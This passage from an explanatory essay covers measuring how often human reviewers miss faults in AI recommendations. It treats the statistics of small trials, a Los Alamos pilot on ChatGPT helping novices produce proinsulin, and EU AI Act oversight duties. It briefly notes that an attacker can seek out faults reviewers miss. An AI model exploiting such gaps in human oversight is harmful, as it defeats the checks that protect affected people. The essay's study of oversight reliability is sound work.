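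To measure the miss rate, the company does not need a control group. It needs a fair sample of its reviewers and of the faults they will face. If reviewers miss a share p of faults, the chance that they miss none of n independent faults is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. It is roughly 3 divided by n:

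| Faults tested, none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If reviewers miss none of 300 faults, their miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. One miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to 2.1%. If the AI system produces 1,000 faults a year, reviewers with a 1% miss rate would let through about ten.

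These limits are valid only if the trials are independent. Thirty reviewers who each judge ten faults also make 300 decisions. But if each person either always catches this kind of fault or always misses it, the test contains only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5%. Similarly, a test in which 300 people all judge the same fault provides strong evidence about that fault but very little about others.

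The limit also applies only to faults like those in the test. If the test left out a kind of fault that makes up a tenth of real faults, and reviewers miss half of those and 1% of the rest, they miss about 6% overall. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the same point about misuse. If a study finds no danger along one route, other routes may still be dangerous. The problem is worse when there is an attacker, who can search for the faults that reviewers miss. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight arrangements can become targets.

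The fault rate in a test also matters, because people miss more faults when faults are rare, as Epping and colleagues found with cancerous cells. If 1% of recommendations at work are faulty, a test with the same fault rate would need 30,000 recommendations to include 300 faults. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 500 hours. The company could spread out the reviewing by hiding planted faults in ordinary work, provided it removed any approved faults before they caused harm.

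Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) doubt that statistical tests should be the main goal of human experiments. They ran a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed all the steps. After a second attempt for those who had failed, laboratory tests confirmed proinsulin for three people with ChatGPT and two without.

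With only five people in each group, these results cannot show whether ChatGPT helped. Even if everyone with ChatGPT had succeeded and everyone without it had failed, the p-value would have been 0.008, which is above the threshold that Kelly and colleagues recommend.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and conditions vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in such studies. They would rather collect detailed records of what people do, including the number and type of mistakes at each step. While preparing the study, for example, they saw an earlier version of ChatGPT tell volunteers to press red buttons on equipment that had none. This led them to suggest, as a comparison of success rates would not have, that an AI system could limit misuse by refusing to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

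Observation of this kind would also be useful for the approval prompt. If a reviewer approves a fault because the evidence panel cuts off the last page of a document, the company can fix the panel without waiting for a statistically significant result. A single miss would disprove a claim that reviewers always catch a certain fault. The company can also use detailed records to decide which kinds of fault to include in a larger test.

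A company needs counts, not only descriptions, to decide whether human review is reliable enough for riskier cases. Differences between people are a reason to test more of them, since a small group may happen to include only careful reviewers. A company that treats human review as a safeguard needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies, although Romero-Severson and colleagues say that regulators and designers do not yet need one.

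They propose starting with at least 100 people to observe successes that occur about 1% of the time. That gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one success, which may be enough for exploration. But if none of the 100 succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

The two approaches overlap. Kelly and colleagues also ask for recordings and interviews, and Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend large studies that could form the basis for quicker tests of future AI systems. The company could watch ten reviewers closely to find out how they miss faults, then use those findings to design a test with hundreds of faults.

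### Writing oversight into law

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, human oversight of high-risk AI systems must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

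- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

A separate provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

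None of these duties is in force yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. The Annex III duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

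Article 14 does not say what share of faults people must catch, so a company could meet a loose reading of it with a training course and a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists of this kind with experiments that test whether people detect and override errors. Checklists are cheap but may approve oversight that does not work. Experiments take money and expertise, and it is unclear how often companies should repeat them after the AI system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding an experiment when its results are unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

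The AI Act's duty on automation bias will reduce harm only if people who are aware of the bias rely less on faulty output. A provider might show in a randomised trial that training makes people more aware, but this would not show that they catch more errors. Similarly, a fall in trust after a prompt does not show that the prompt works by lowering trust. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the duty will be hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. If regulators measured errors caught instead of awareness, they would not need to know whether awareness helps people catch errors.

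A law could instead prescribe a design, such as a 20-second wait before every approval. Lawmakers would then need evidence from many AI systems, tasks and workforces, because one successful trial is weak evidence about the rest. Suppose the wait lowers acceptance of faulty recommendations by 10 points on average, but its true effect varies between workplaces with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the wait would increase acceptance of faulty recommendations in about one workplace in ten. Langer and colleagues recommend combining studies in meta-analyses, which can estimate this variation as well as the average. Evidence about mechanisms could help lawmakers avoid rules that are too specific. If the wait works by giving people time to check, a rule requiring adequate time to check may suit more workplaces than a fixed 20 seconds.

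Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before an organisation acts on it. This is the only specific number in the article, which gives no figure for errors. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

How much protection a second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each person misses 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. But suppose a fifth of false matches are hard to spot, each person misses half of those, and neither misses any others. Each still misses 10%, but together they miss 5%. To measure this, a regulator would have to give both people the same false matches and count how many both miss.
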